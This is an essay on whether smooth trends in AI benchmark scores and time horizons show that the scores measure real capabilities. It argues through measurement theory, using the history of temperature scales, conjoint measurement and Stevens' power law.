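# Do smooth trends show that AI capability scores measure something real?

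## The regularities and the inference drawn from them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the tasks to an AI system, usually a large language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text), and report a score such as the percentage it got right. When they plot these scores against the computation used to train each system, or against its release date, the points tend to fall along a smooth curve. Many readers infer from the smoothness that the scores measure something real, as a thermometer measures temperature, but this inference can be wrong even when every data point is correct.

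### Scores, capabilities and latent abilities

A *score* is the number a test assigns to a system. A *capability* is what the system can do in some domain, on tasks both inside and outside the test. If a model correctly answers 80% of a set of school mathematics problems, its score is 80%, but its capability also covers problems outside the set. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticizes AI researchers for mostly reporting the score as though it were the capability, and lists ways the two can differ. A model may have seen the questions during training, annotators may have labelled wrong answers as right, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift the result considerably. Social scientists would call a capability a *construct*, meaning a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly the way they measure a person's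 height.

A *latent ability* is a number that a statistical model infers for each system to explain its pattern of scores. The usual tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of success depends on the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a model of this kind to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A latent ability is the output of an equation rather than the capability itself, though it doesn't depend on the quirks of any one benchmark. Ho and colleagues assume that one number can represent everything a model can do. They state that this assumption is false but keep it because it is simple and the results look sensible.

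### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Scales differ in how much information their numbers carry about what they represent. In 1946 the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve that information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes his scheme.

Exam ranks form an ordinal scale. They give the order of the students' scores but not the gaps between them, which could be one mark or thirty. A monotone rescaling, which is any change that keeps the order but may stretch or squeeze the gaps, therefore loses no information. Labelling the top three places 1, 50 and 51 tells a reader as much as labelling them 1, 2 and 3.

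Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, so differences are meaningful. Because the zero point is arbitrary, ratios are not meaningful, and an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. The only changes to the scale that preserve order and equal differences are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The Kelvin scale starts from a true zero, so it is a ratio scale. The same two objects are at about 333 K and 303 K, so one is about 10% hotter than the other.

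A number's scale type depends on the quantity it is used to measure, so the same number can have two scale types. A score of 80% is twice 40% as a count of questions answered, but as measures of mathematical capability the two scores may only give a ranking. Similarly, ten minutes is twice five minutes, but a system that manages ten-minute tasks need not be twice as capable as one that manages five-minute tasks.

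### The power law and the logistic curve

A power law has the form

$$y = a\,x^{b}, \qquad \log y = \log a + b \log x.$$

A power law, $y = ax^b$, becomes a straight line of slope $b$ when both axes are logarithmic. The best-known example in AI concerns *loss*, a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Loss falls with *training compute* $C$, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly as $L = c/C^{\gamma} + h$, where $h$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The plot is straight only after $h$ is subtracted from the loss. If $\gamma$ were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%.

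Loss has no upper limit, while a percentage score has to stay between 0 and 100. For scores, researchers therefore use the logistic curve, the standard kind of sigmoid:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \log C)}}, \qquad \log\frac{S}{1-S} = \alpha + \beta \log C.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets where the rise happens and $\beta$ sets how steep it is. On a logarithmic compute axis the curve is a stretched S, flat at the bottom, steepest at a score of one half, and flat again at the top. Suppose a benchmark's midpoint is at $10^{23}$ operations and $\beta$ is 2 per factor of ten. Models with $10^{22}$, $10^{23}$, $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ operations would then score about 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, so the three tenfold increases in compute add 38, 38 and 10 points. If we plot the logarithm of the odds of success instead, as in the second form of the equation, the same four models are equally spaced on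 a straight line. The two formulas are therefore closely related, because the odds $S/(1-S)$ follow a power law in compute.

Real benchmarks often need a floor and a ceiling as well. Random guessing earns 25% on four-option questions, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which predicts scores from loss rather than from compute, uses

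$$S = \frac{c}{1+e^{-\gamma(L-l)}} + d,$$

where $d$ is the guessing floor, $c$ the distance from floor to ceiling, $l$ the loss at the midpoint and $\gamma$ the steepness (negative, since scores rise as loss falls).

### Three regularities

Scores on many benchmarks follow a sigmoid in the logarithm of training compute. Kearns credits Owen's 2024 work on predicting benchmark scores with finding that a logistic function related the two most accurately, and Ho and colleagues describe scores as roughly sigmoidal in both time and compute. On the flat left end of the curve, scores alone don't show where the rise will begin. This was a practical problem for the fits in *Densing Law of LLMs*, because most of the small models trained for them performed at the level of guessing.

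Models from many developers can share one curve, but not when their performance is plotted against compute, because some developers get more out of each operation than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected 77 published models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama-2. Their observational scaling law replaces compute with a few numbers extracted from the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. When performance on several harder tasks was plotted against those numbers, models from different families followed the same sigmoid curves. One extracted number accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the ordinary benchmarks, and within each family it rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute ($R^2$ above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Ruan and colleagues could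 also predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model acts step by step, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

The length of software tasks that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially with release date. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI systems attempt the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% *time horizon* as the human completion time at which a fitted curve predicts that the system will succeed half the time. GPT-4's is about four minutes. An exponential trend is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, and an exponential fitted METR's data for 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks and found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days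 since 2019 (growth of about 3.6 times a year) and every 131 days since 2023 (nearly 7 times a year).

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that the exponential growth in horizons is an empirical finding, because METR uses release dates only to plot the horizons, not to estimate them. Similarly, Ho and colleagues fit their latent abilities without dates or compute, and these abilities rise by about 0.55 units a year at the frontier. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

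The word "stable" needs qualification, however. Epoch AI tested four capability metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. Measurement has also lagged behind the models, and METR marks readings above 16 hours on the 2026 version of its task set as unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities are still on an exponential path, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

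### The inference

The time-horizon chart has picked up distinguished company. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times story, introduces it by way of Gordon Moore's observation that the density of components on a chip kept doubling. Nguyen and Fithian cite another writer's comparison with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Comparisons like these lend weight to an argument that one can write in three lines:

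1. The relation between the scores and something else (compute, release date, other scores) is stable and simple.
2. A meaningless number would not behave that way.
3. Hence the score measures a real quantity.

"Simple" means that a curve with two or three adjustable constants will do, and "stable" that the curve goes on holding for systems built after someone fitted it. Both are things one can test. The second premise carries most of the weight, and it is really a claim about probabilities. Write $R$ for the regularity and $Q$ for the hypothesis that the score measures a real quantity. By Bayes' rule,

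$$\frac{P(Q \mid R)}{P(\text{not } Q \mid R)} = \frac{P(Q)}{P(\text{not } Q)} \times \frac{P(R \mid Q)}{P(R \mid \text{not } Q)}.$$

If a smooth trend would appear nine times in ten when the quantity is real and one time in ten when it isn't, seeing the trend multiplies the odds that the quantity is real by nine. The odds wouldn't change if the trend were equally likely in both cases. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case that smooth trends are unlikely without a real quantity. The choice of scale, tasks or models to report might also produce a smooth trend, as might developers training towards the test.

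Moore's law and the Keeling Curve describe physical quantities, components on a chip and carbon dioxide in the air, that could be measured before anyone drew a trend through them. An AI time horizon, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is a statistical estimate and not a direct reading of a physical quantity. Confidence in the chip counts came before the trend, whereas the inference about AI uses the trend to justify confidence in the quantity.

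Philosophers also disagree about what it means to measure a real quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, realists take measurement to be the estimation of properties that exist independently of anyone's mind. On model-based accounts, measurement is the coherent assignment of values to a model's parameters, so a latent ability that fits the scores well already comes close to being measured. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, holds that what counts as AI capability depends on the operations and scales people choose for measuring it. The inference from smooth trends is interesting mainly in its realist form, because the model-based form adds little to the observation that the model fits the scores.

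### Three possible conclusions

The most modest conclusion to draw from a smooth trend is that the score ranks systems correctly, so that a higher score means more of whatever it measures. Any monotone rescaling of the score preserves this order. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two products, or to say that this year's systems beat last year's, as long as the difference is large. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) puts the error bars at about a factor of two in each direction and sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

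A stronger conclusion is that the intervals between scores are meaningful. Any statement about the speed of progress or the size of a lead depends on this. Ho and colleagues rely on intervals when they place the model o1-mini half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. The time-horizon chart is easily read the same way, because every doubling takes up the same height on the page. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty, though the order of the systems can still be right. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

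The most ambitious conclusion is that the score measures the capability it is named after. Kearns explains that, under the usual test, scores on different mathematics benchmarks should correlate with one another, and more strongly than any of them does with scores on a geography quiz. If all the scores correlate equally, they are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Kearns argues that the main factor earlier researchers extracted from benchmark scores was largely a stand-in for model size. Model size is real and would produce smooth trends, but it isn't a capability.

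Time horizons raise the same question of naming. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in an actual kitchen at about two minutes. Newsroom America reports that in the November 2026 update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. "The length of software task AI can complete" may be a fair name for what the chart shows, but "the length of task AI can complete" is too broad.

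Evidence for one of these conclusions doesn't automatically support the next. A score could measure exactly the capability in its name and still be good only for ranking, or have well-behaved intervals and the wrong name. Someone judging the inference can take the checks in this order:

1. Settle what a law has to show before it can vouch for a measure, with temperature as the precedent.
2. Find out whether the law's constants depend on the response scale, as the exponents in Stevens' power law do.
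3. Rescale the scores and see whether the trend keeps its shape.
4. Trace how text-prediction loss turns into task scores.
5. Test whether one curve really fits many model families.
6. Weigh what a correlation with training compute is worth.
7. Rework the exponential growth of time horizons with different tasks and assumptions.
8. Look for selection, selective reporting and training aimed at the test.
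9. Examine trend breaks, sudden jumps, and inverse scaling, where scores get worse as models grow.

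## Deciding what a law would have to show: the case of temperature

Temperature is the usual precedent for turning a rough ranking into a real measurement. People could tell hot from cold long before anyone could say that two steps up in heat were equal, and developing that ability took about two and a half centuries. Psychologists often cite this history to defend their measurements, and defenders of AI capability scores could do the same. But only some of the laws that experimenters found during that period were evidence that thermometers worked.

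### The problem of nomic measurement

A glass thermometer shows the height of a liquid column, and we infer the temperature from the height by means of a law. Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, calls the resulting difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means concerning laws). The lecture notes NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, which follow Chang's 2004 book of that name, divide it into four steps:

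1. We want to measure a quantity $X$, here temperature.
2. We can't observe $X$, so we infer it from something observable, $Y$, here the height of the column.
3. The inference needs a law, $X = f(Y)$.
4. To test whether $f$ has the right form, we would need to know $X$ and $Y$ separately, but we only get $X$ by way of $f$.

The steps read the same with "capability" for $X$ and "benchmark score" for $Y$.

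Suppose a workman fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each one 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. Chang gives the readings when all three are at the same temperature:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If a bath is heated so that the mercury thermometer rises 25 degrees every ten minutes, the heating is steady by mercury. Over the same four periods, the alcohol thermometer rises by 22, 22, 26 and 30 degrees, and the water thermometer by 5, 21, 31 and 43, so by water the heating speeds up a lot. All three thermometers produce smooth curves and put the five moments in the same order. But only the mercury readings show steady heating, and the curves alone can't establish whether mercury is right. The thermometers'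 agreement at 0 and 100 doesn't help either, because the workman put those marks there.

### From fixed points to Kelvin

Experimenters first looked for events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that every thermometer maker used a different standard. Proposals for a common one included the melting point of butter, the temperature of deep cellars, the greatest summer heat and, from Isaac Newton, the heat of blood. Such a fixed point can be checked without a numerical scale. A *thermoscope*, which shows only whether one thing is hotter than another, is enough to test whether melting ice is always equally cold. People trusted thermoscopes because the readings mostly agreed with bodily sensation, and then used the instruments to correct sensation. If you warm one hand and chill the other, the same lukewarm water feels cool to the first and warm to the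 second, while a thermoscope gives one reading.

Boiling water was a poor fixed point. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, and the purified water boiled at 112.2 °C. By 1869 Georg Krebs had reached 200 °C. Thermometer makers avoided the problem by using the steam above the water, but around 1880 John Aitken found that steam is only reliable if the air contains dust. Chang treats it as luck that the fixed points worked. According to NYU's notes, they did so because ordinary water contains a lot of air, and the air around it a lot of dust.

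Fixed points settle two numbers and leave everything between them open. In 1772 De Luc tried to fill the gap by mixing. If a mass $m_1$ of water at temperature $T_1$ is mixed with a mass $m_2$ at $T_2$, the mixture should reach

$$T = \frac{m_1T_1 + m_2T_2}{m_1 + m_2}.$$

On De Luc's scale, where water boils at 80, equal parts of freezing and boiling water should give 40. In that mixture the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers.

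The formula assumes, however, that heating water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing was of little use until someone had settled whether this was true, and argued on theoretical grounds that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated. René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were cooler. Checking the assumption requires knowing that the degrees are equal, which is what De Luc was trying to establish.

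Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, set a more modest test, which was that thermometers of the same type should agree even when they were built differently. Mercury thermometers failed it. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 °C of each other up to 340 °C.

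This test of *comparability* needs hardly any theory of heat, only the assumption that a body has one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value. But the test may be inconclusive, because several types of thermometer might each pass and still disagree with one another, or every type might fail. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a different gas drifted almost 3 °C from the air thermometer by 320 °C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* rightly treats comparability as a minimal condition, since Regnault had shown that air thermometers were consistent, not that they were correct, and they could all share the same distortion.

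William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that didn't depend on any substance. He found it in Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine, which draws heat from a hot body, does some work and passes heat on to a cold body. Carnot had argued that the efficiency of such an engine depends only on the two temperatures. For a tiny temperature difference $dT$ and heat $Q$, Thomson wrote the work as

$$dW = Q\,\mu\,dT.$$

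Thomson's 1848 scale makes $\mu$ constant, so that each degree yields the same work from a unit of heat. By 1854 James Joule had persuaded him that engines convert heat into work, and Thomson adopted a second scale on which $\mu = J/T$, where $J$ converts units of heat into units of work. On that scale the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given out, $T_1/T_2 = Q_1/Q_2$. This is the basis of the modern Kelvin scale.

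Both definitions are free of mercury, alcohol and air, and yet they disagree about intervals. Write $\theta$ for temperature on the 1848 scale and $\mu_0$ for its constant. Equating the work gives

$$\mu_0\,d\theta = J\,\frac{dT}{T}, \qquad \theta = \frac{J}{\mu_0}\log T + \text{constant}.$$

Thomson's 1848 temperature scale is a logarithm of the later one. According to NYU's notes, he calculated from steam data that 200° on the air thermometer was only about 180° on the 1848 scale. He described the assumption behind the later definition as "more convenient". So even with an excellent theory, there was still a choice between measuring temperature by a quantity or by its logarithm.

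Nobody can build Carnot's engine, so Joule and Thomson applied the definition indirectly. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would match the 1854 scale exactly. An ideal gas forced through a narrow opening would also keep its temperature, while a real gas usually cools slightly. Joule and Thomson measured this cooling in real gases and used it to calculate corrections. They found that the air thermometer was off by about 0.04 degrees at 40 °C and 0.4 degrees at 300 °C.

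They measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, which made the reasoning circular. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier's 1887 method deals with this by repetition. One assumes that the air thermometer is nearly right, estimates the correction, recalibrates the thermometer and estimates again. The procedure is still circular, but it can visibly fail, because the corrections might not shrink from round to round, or thermometers filled with different gases might not converge on the same readings.

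### Operationalists, conventionalists, realists and coherentists

One philosophical response is operationalism, which holds that a quantity is whatever a given procedure yields. Percy Bridgman, the physicist who put the view most strongly, in 1927, held that length measured by ruler and length measured by light pulse are strictly two concepts. Temperature measured by a mercury thermometer and temperature measured by a water thermometer would then also be two quantities, so readings of 50 and 26 wouldn't conflict. Each AI benchmark would likewise measure its own quantity perfectly, whether or not its scores followed a trend. This makes every instrument reliable by definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the reasons most philosophers abandoned the view.

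Conventionalists such as Ernst Mach hold that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people choose a standard liquid. More sophisticated conventionalists hold that people should choose whichever thermometer makes the laws of heat simplest. That is a sensible policy, but anyone who follows it can't then cite the simplicity of those laws as evidence for the thermometer. Similarly, researchers who pick a scale because it straightens a trend can't cite the straight trend as evidence for the scale.

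Realists believe that a body has a true temperature whether or not anyone measures it, and that at most one of the three liquids tracks it correctly. They can explain what measurement error is, and they can say that different methods tend to agree because they respond to the same true temperature. But realists have no way to compare a reading with the true temperature without relying on some method of measurement.

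Coherentists accept the circle but deny that it is vicious. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, attributes this position to Chang and to Bas van Fraassen. On their account, scientists have to answer "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring it?" together, using better instruments to refine the theory and better theory to correct the instruments. Tal also faults conventionalists for overlooking the experiments. Scientists standardized on air not merely for convenience but because air thermometers gave reproducible results.

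In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2019) accepts that measurement involves such loops but argues that its success still reveals facts about the world. The main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the jittering of small particles in a fluid, and Robert Millikan from the charge on oil drops, where the same jittering was noise. Others used the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. These methods all assume that matter consists of particles, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for that, but they arrive at nearly the same value without assuming it in advance.

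Isaac and the coherentists would both look for agreement between methods that rest on different assumptions, though they differ over what it proves. Two AI benchmarks with the same question format, source of questions and marking scheme provide much less of this evidence than two independent benchmarks would.

### Getting intervals from order alone

Length is easy to measure because laying rods end to end adds their lengths. Temperatures and abilities don't add in this way. For example, combining two buckets of water at 40 °C gives a larger bucket of water at 40 °C. The physicist Norman Campbell concluded that sensations could not be fundamentally measured because they don't add either. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced *additive conjoint measurement*, a theory showing that certain patterns of order can replace laying rods end to end.

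Conjoint measurement applies when two factors jointly produce a result, as temperature and pressure determine the volume of a gas. It only requires that we can rank the results. Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, describe the question as whether a monotone rescaling can remove the interaction between the factors, meaning that some increasing function $M$ turns every result $d_{ij}$ into a sum of one term for each factor.

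$$M(d_{ij}) = a_i + b_j$$

Take three invented AI systems and three kinds of task, with success rates in percent:

| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| System Q | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| System R | 50 | 70 | 80 |

The rows must come in the same order in every column, and the columns in the same order in every row. That holds here. A sharper condition is *double cancellation*. Number the rows and columns 1 to 3. If

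$$d_{21} > d_{12} \quad\text{and}\quad d_{32} > d_{23}, \quad\text{then}\quad d_{31} > d_{13}.$$

To see why, suppose the results are sums. The first two inequalities become $a_2 + b_1 > a_1 + b_2$ and $a_3 + b_2 > a_2 + b_3$. Adding them cancels $a_2$ and $b_2$, leaving $a_3 + b_1 > a_1 + b_3$.

In the table, Q scores higher on hard tasks than P does on medium ones (30 against 20), and R scores higher on medium tasks than Q does on easy ones (70 against 65). If the order of the scores depends on the sum of a system's ability and a task's easiness, R must then score higher on hard tasks than P does on easy ones, and it does (50 against 45). Abilities of 0, 3 and 8 for P, Q and R, with easiness values of 0, 2 and 6 for hard, medium and easy tasks, give sums in the same order as the scores. If P's score on easy tasks were 60 instead of 45, the rows and columns would keep their order, but R's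 score on hard tasks would be lower than P's on easy ones. No rescaling that preserves the order of the percentages could then turn the table into sums.

The original table also shows how the order of scores can give information about intervals. R scores higher on medium tasks than Q does on easy ones, so the step from Q to R is larger than the step from medium to easy. P scores higher on easy tasks than Q does on medium ones (45 against 40), so the step from medium to easy is larger than the step from P to Q. The gap between Q and R is therefore larger than the gap between P and Q. We can't infer this from the raw percentage differences, because the two gaps are equal on hard tasks, the gap between Q and R is larger on medium tasks, and the gap between P and Q is larger on easy tasks.

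A 3×3 table gives only a few such comparisons. Larger tables with finer steps give more, and if some further technical conditions hold, the values are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, which makes the scale an interval scale. Luce and Narens (1983) point out that products represent the results equally well, with each sum being the logarithm of the corresponding product. This is the same choice Thomson had between two temperature scales, and the ordering of the results doesn't determine which to use.

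Perline and colleagues stress that passing both conditions doesn't guarantee that a table is additive, and that the original theory gave no way to tell a real violation from noise. They favoured a statistical version, the Rasch model, and tried it on nine facts about the backgrounds of 490 released prisoners. The overall fit looked good, even suspiciously good, but six of the nine items failed a more specific check of whether an item's difficulty stayed the same for people with low and high totals.

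### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychometrics, the field that builds psychological tests, has skipped this work. He says psychometricians assume that attributes such as intelligence have the structure of a quantity and have made no serious attempt to find out. Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numbers according to a rule hides this gap, because any test with a marking scheme meets it. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that item response theory does test the assumption. Researchers start from the hypothesis that the attribute is quantitative, fit a model, and count a good fit as indirect support. Judging by the prisoner data, their conclusion then depends heavily on which checks they run.

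Michell also makes the bolder claim that many human attributes aren't quantities at all, so no future test could measure them as quantities. Harder mathematics problems require different knowledge and strategies, not just more of what easy ones require. If the step from easy to moderate problems differs in kind from the step from moderate to hard, the sizes of the two steps can't be compared. Levels of ability could then be ranked, but the differences between them would have no size.

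Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, finds three faults with this argument. First, force is certainly a quantity but isn't a "stuff", so ability could be a quantity even if, as Michell complains, there is no uniform "stuff" of which people have more or less. Second, the argument implies that ability isn't even ordinal. If ability is just a collection of skills, two students can't be ranked when each solved a problem the other couldn't solve. AI systems often differ in this way. Third, and most importantly, psychometricians can treat ability as an underlying cause that the skills reveal, rather than as the skills themselves, and whether that cause is a quantity remains open.

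That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it only keeps the possibility alive.

Larroulet Philippi accepts that anyone who proposes a hidden quantity must make claims about it that are specific enough to be wrong, and that researchers in the human sciences rarely make such claims.

Charles Richter's 1935 earthquake scale shows how the burden can be met. Richter treated magnitude as whatever drives the swing of a particular seismometer, after allowing for other influences such as distance. This predicts that stations in different places should assign the same earthquake the same magnitude, and that the ratio between the swings of two earthquakes should be the same at every distance. The Lexile programme for reading ability permits similar tests because it calculates a text's difficulty in advance from sentence length and word rarity. Easy and hard questions should then give the same estimate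 of a student's ability, and the ratio of two students' odds of success should stay constant as the questions get harder. Larroulet Philippi claims only that Lexile can be tested, not that it has succeeded.

### Marks of an informative regularity

A smooth trend is evidence that a measure tracks a real quantity only if the trend would be unlikely otherwise. Some laws from the history of thermometry meet this standard and others provide no such evidence, for reasons that also apply to AI scores.

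The scoring method must not fix the law's form in advance. Mercury expands in perfect proportion to temperature when we measure temperature with a mercury thermometer, but only because the thermometer's scale is based on that expansion. Similarly, most item response models assume a sigmoid between latent ability and the chance of success, so we should expect a sigmoid when we plot scores against the fitted abilities. The growth of those abilities over time is more informative, because Ho and colleagues fitted them without using dates.

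It must also have been possible for the data to contradict the law. Regnault's comparability test was worth running because thermometers could fail it, and mercury ones did. The three liquids could hardly have disagreed at 0 and 100, because the thermometers were calibrated at those points. Similarly, a curve with two adjustable constants can be fitted through any two points, and a flexible enough curve can be fitted close to many more.

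Correctly predicting cases outside the data used to fit a law is stronger evidence for it than closely fitting that data. Richter's first data came only from Southern California, and the attempt to extend his scale elsewhere exposed faults that led to better scales. Ruan and colleagues' forecast of GPT-4's performance from weaker models is evidence of this kind, but it supports the stability of the relation more than the scale. Similarly, Chang's table lets anyone predict a water thermometer's reading from a mercury thermometer's, but this does not make the water thermometer's degrees any more equal.

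Finally, the law has to hold under every rescaling that the evidence still permits. If experimenters have established only an order, that includes any rescaling that preserves the order. Rankings and double cancellation hold under all such rescalings, but "the bath is heating steadily" and claims of exponential growth do not. For example, a body whose temperature doubles every hour on Thomson's 1854 scale gains the same number of degrees every hour on his 1848 scale. On any view, the exponential trend in time horizons is a fact about minutes of human work. Reading it as exponential growth in capability requires a reason to measure capability in minutes rather than in their logarithm.

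## Learning from Stevens' power law, whose exponents depend on the response scale

Psychophysicists, who study how the strength of a sensation depends on the strength of the stimulus, argued about whether smooth curves show that something real is being measured long before anyone plotted AI scores. In the 1950s, S. S. Stevens found that people's ratings of brightness, loudness and many other sensations followed a power law, and he concluded that the ratings measured sensation. The law still describes averaged ratings well. But the same ratings are equally consistent with sensation growing logarithmically, and the exponents change with how experimenters ask people to respond.

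### Magnitude estimation

In a magnitude estimation experiment, the experimenter shows people a light, calls its brightness 10, and asks them to rate other lights in proportion. A light that seems twice as bright should get 20, and one that seems half as bright should get 5. The average ratings fall close to

$$R = k\,I^{\,n},$$

where $R$ is the number people give, $I$ is the physical intensity, $k$ depends on the units, and the exponent $n$ differs from one sense to another. The following exponents come from a longer list of Stevens's results in RIT's *Stevens' Power Law*, and the last column works out what each one implies.

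| Sensation | Exponent | Doubling the stimulus multiplies the rating by |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness (target in the dark) | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Loudness (by sound pressure) | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | 2 |
| Heaviness | 1.45 | 2.7 |
| Electric shock | 3.5 | 11 |

Even the choice of physical quantity affects the exponents. Sound intensity is proportional to the square of sound pressure, so a loudness exponent of 0.6 for pressure is the same result as 0.3 for intensity. All the loudness exponents below are for pressure.

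In *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, Stevens (1958) stated the law as a rule about sensation, in which equal stimulus ratios correspond to equal sensation ratios. This follows if people give numbers in proportion to what they feel, as the experimenter asks, because $R$ is then the sensation in arbitrary units. That assumption seemed safe because brightness, heaviness and electric shock all produce the same kind of curve, which would be odd if people were picking numbers haphazardly. Stevens limited the law to sensations of "how much", such as loudness, which he separated from those of "what kind and where" in *On the psychophysical law* (Stevens, 1957).

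### Fechner's logarithmic law

Gustav Fechner had reached a different law a century earlier without asking anyone for a number. He started from Weber's law, which holds that the smallest increase people can notice is a fixed fraction of the current intensity. Suppose the fraction is 10%. Starting from an intensity of 100, the just noticeable steps are then at 110, 121, 133 and so on. Fechner thought of measuring a magnitude as counting the equal units that compose it, and he counted each just noticeable step as one unit of sensation. After $m$ steps from the faintest detectable intensity $I_0$, the intensity is $I_0 \times 1.1^m$, so the sensation is

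$$s = m = \frac{\log(I/I_0)}{\log 1.1}, \qquad\text{or in general}\qquad s = a\log\frac{I}{I_0}.$$

Critics have accused Fechner of faulty mathematics since the 1870s, though Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that his derivations are valid. Stevens rejected a more vulnerable part of Fechner's theory, the assumption that all just noticeable differences feel equally large. He measured loudness in sones and pointed out that people confuse tones of 100 and 101 sones more often than tones of 1 and 1.5 sones, even though the first pair differs by twice as many sones. But the sone scale comes from the kind of ratings whose validity was in dispute, so a follower of Fechner had no reason to accept that the first pair differed more in perceived loudness.

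Weber's law can't settle the matter either. Franz Brentano suggested that each just noticeable step adds a fixed fraction of the existing sensation instead of a fixed amount, and under Weber's law such steps add up to a power law.

### Two curves and one set of data

A rating involves two steps. The stimulus produces a sensation, and the person then turns the sensation into a number. Ward, Baumann and colleagues (2015), in *Achieving across-laboratory replicability in psychophysical scaling*, write this as

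$$R = C[P(I)],$$

where $P$ is the perceptual step and $C$ is the reporting step. The experimenter controls $I$ and records $R$, but never observes the sensation in between. Stevens's conclusion requires $C$ to be simple proportion.

Suppose instead that Fechner was right about sensation, and that people report by exponentiating what they feel. Leaving out the threshold $I_0$, which only changes the units,

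$$s = a\log I, \qquad R = e^{\,bs} = e^{\,ab\log I} = I^{\,ab}.$$

The ratings follow a perfect power law with exponent $ab$, although the sensation doesn't. With an exponent of one third, the two accounts compare like this:

| Light intensity | Number given | Brightness according to Stevens | Brightness according to Fechner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2 |
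| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Stevens's account implies that the last tenfold increase in light adds more than four times as much brightness as the first, while Fechner's implies that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Researchers observe only the second column, so more data of this kind wouldn't help decide between the two accounts.

People don't need to do any arithmetic to exponentiate their sensations. If they perceive numbers logarithmically too, so that the step from 1 to 2 feels as large as the step from 10 to 20, they will produce a power law just by picking the number that feels as big as the light feels bright.

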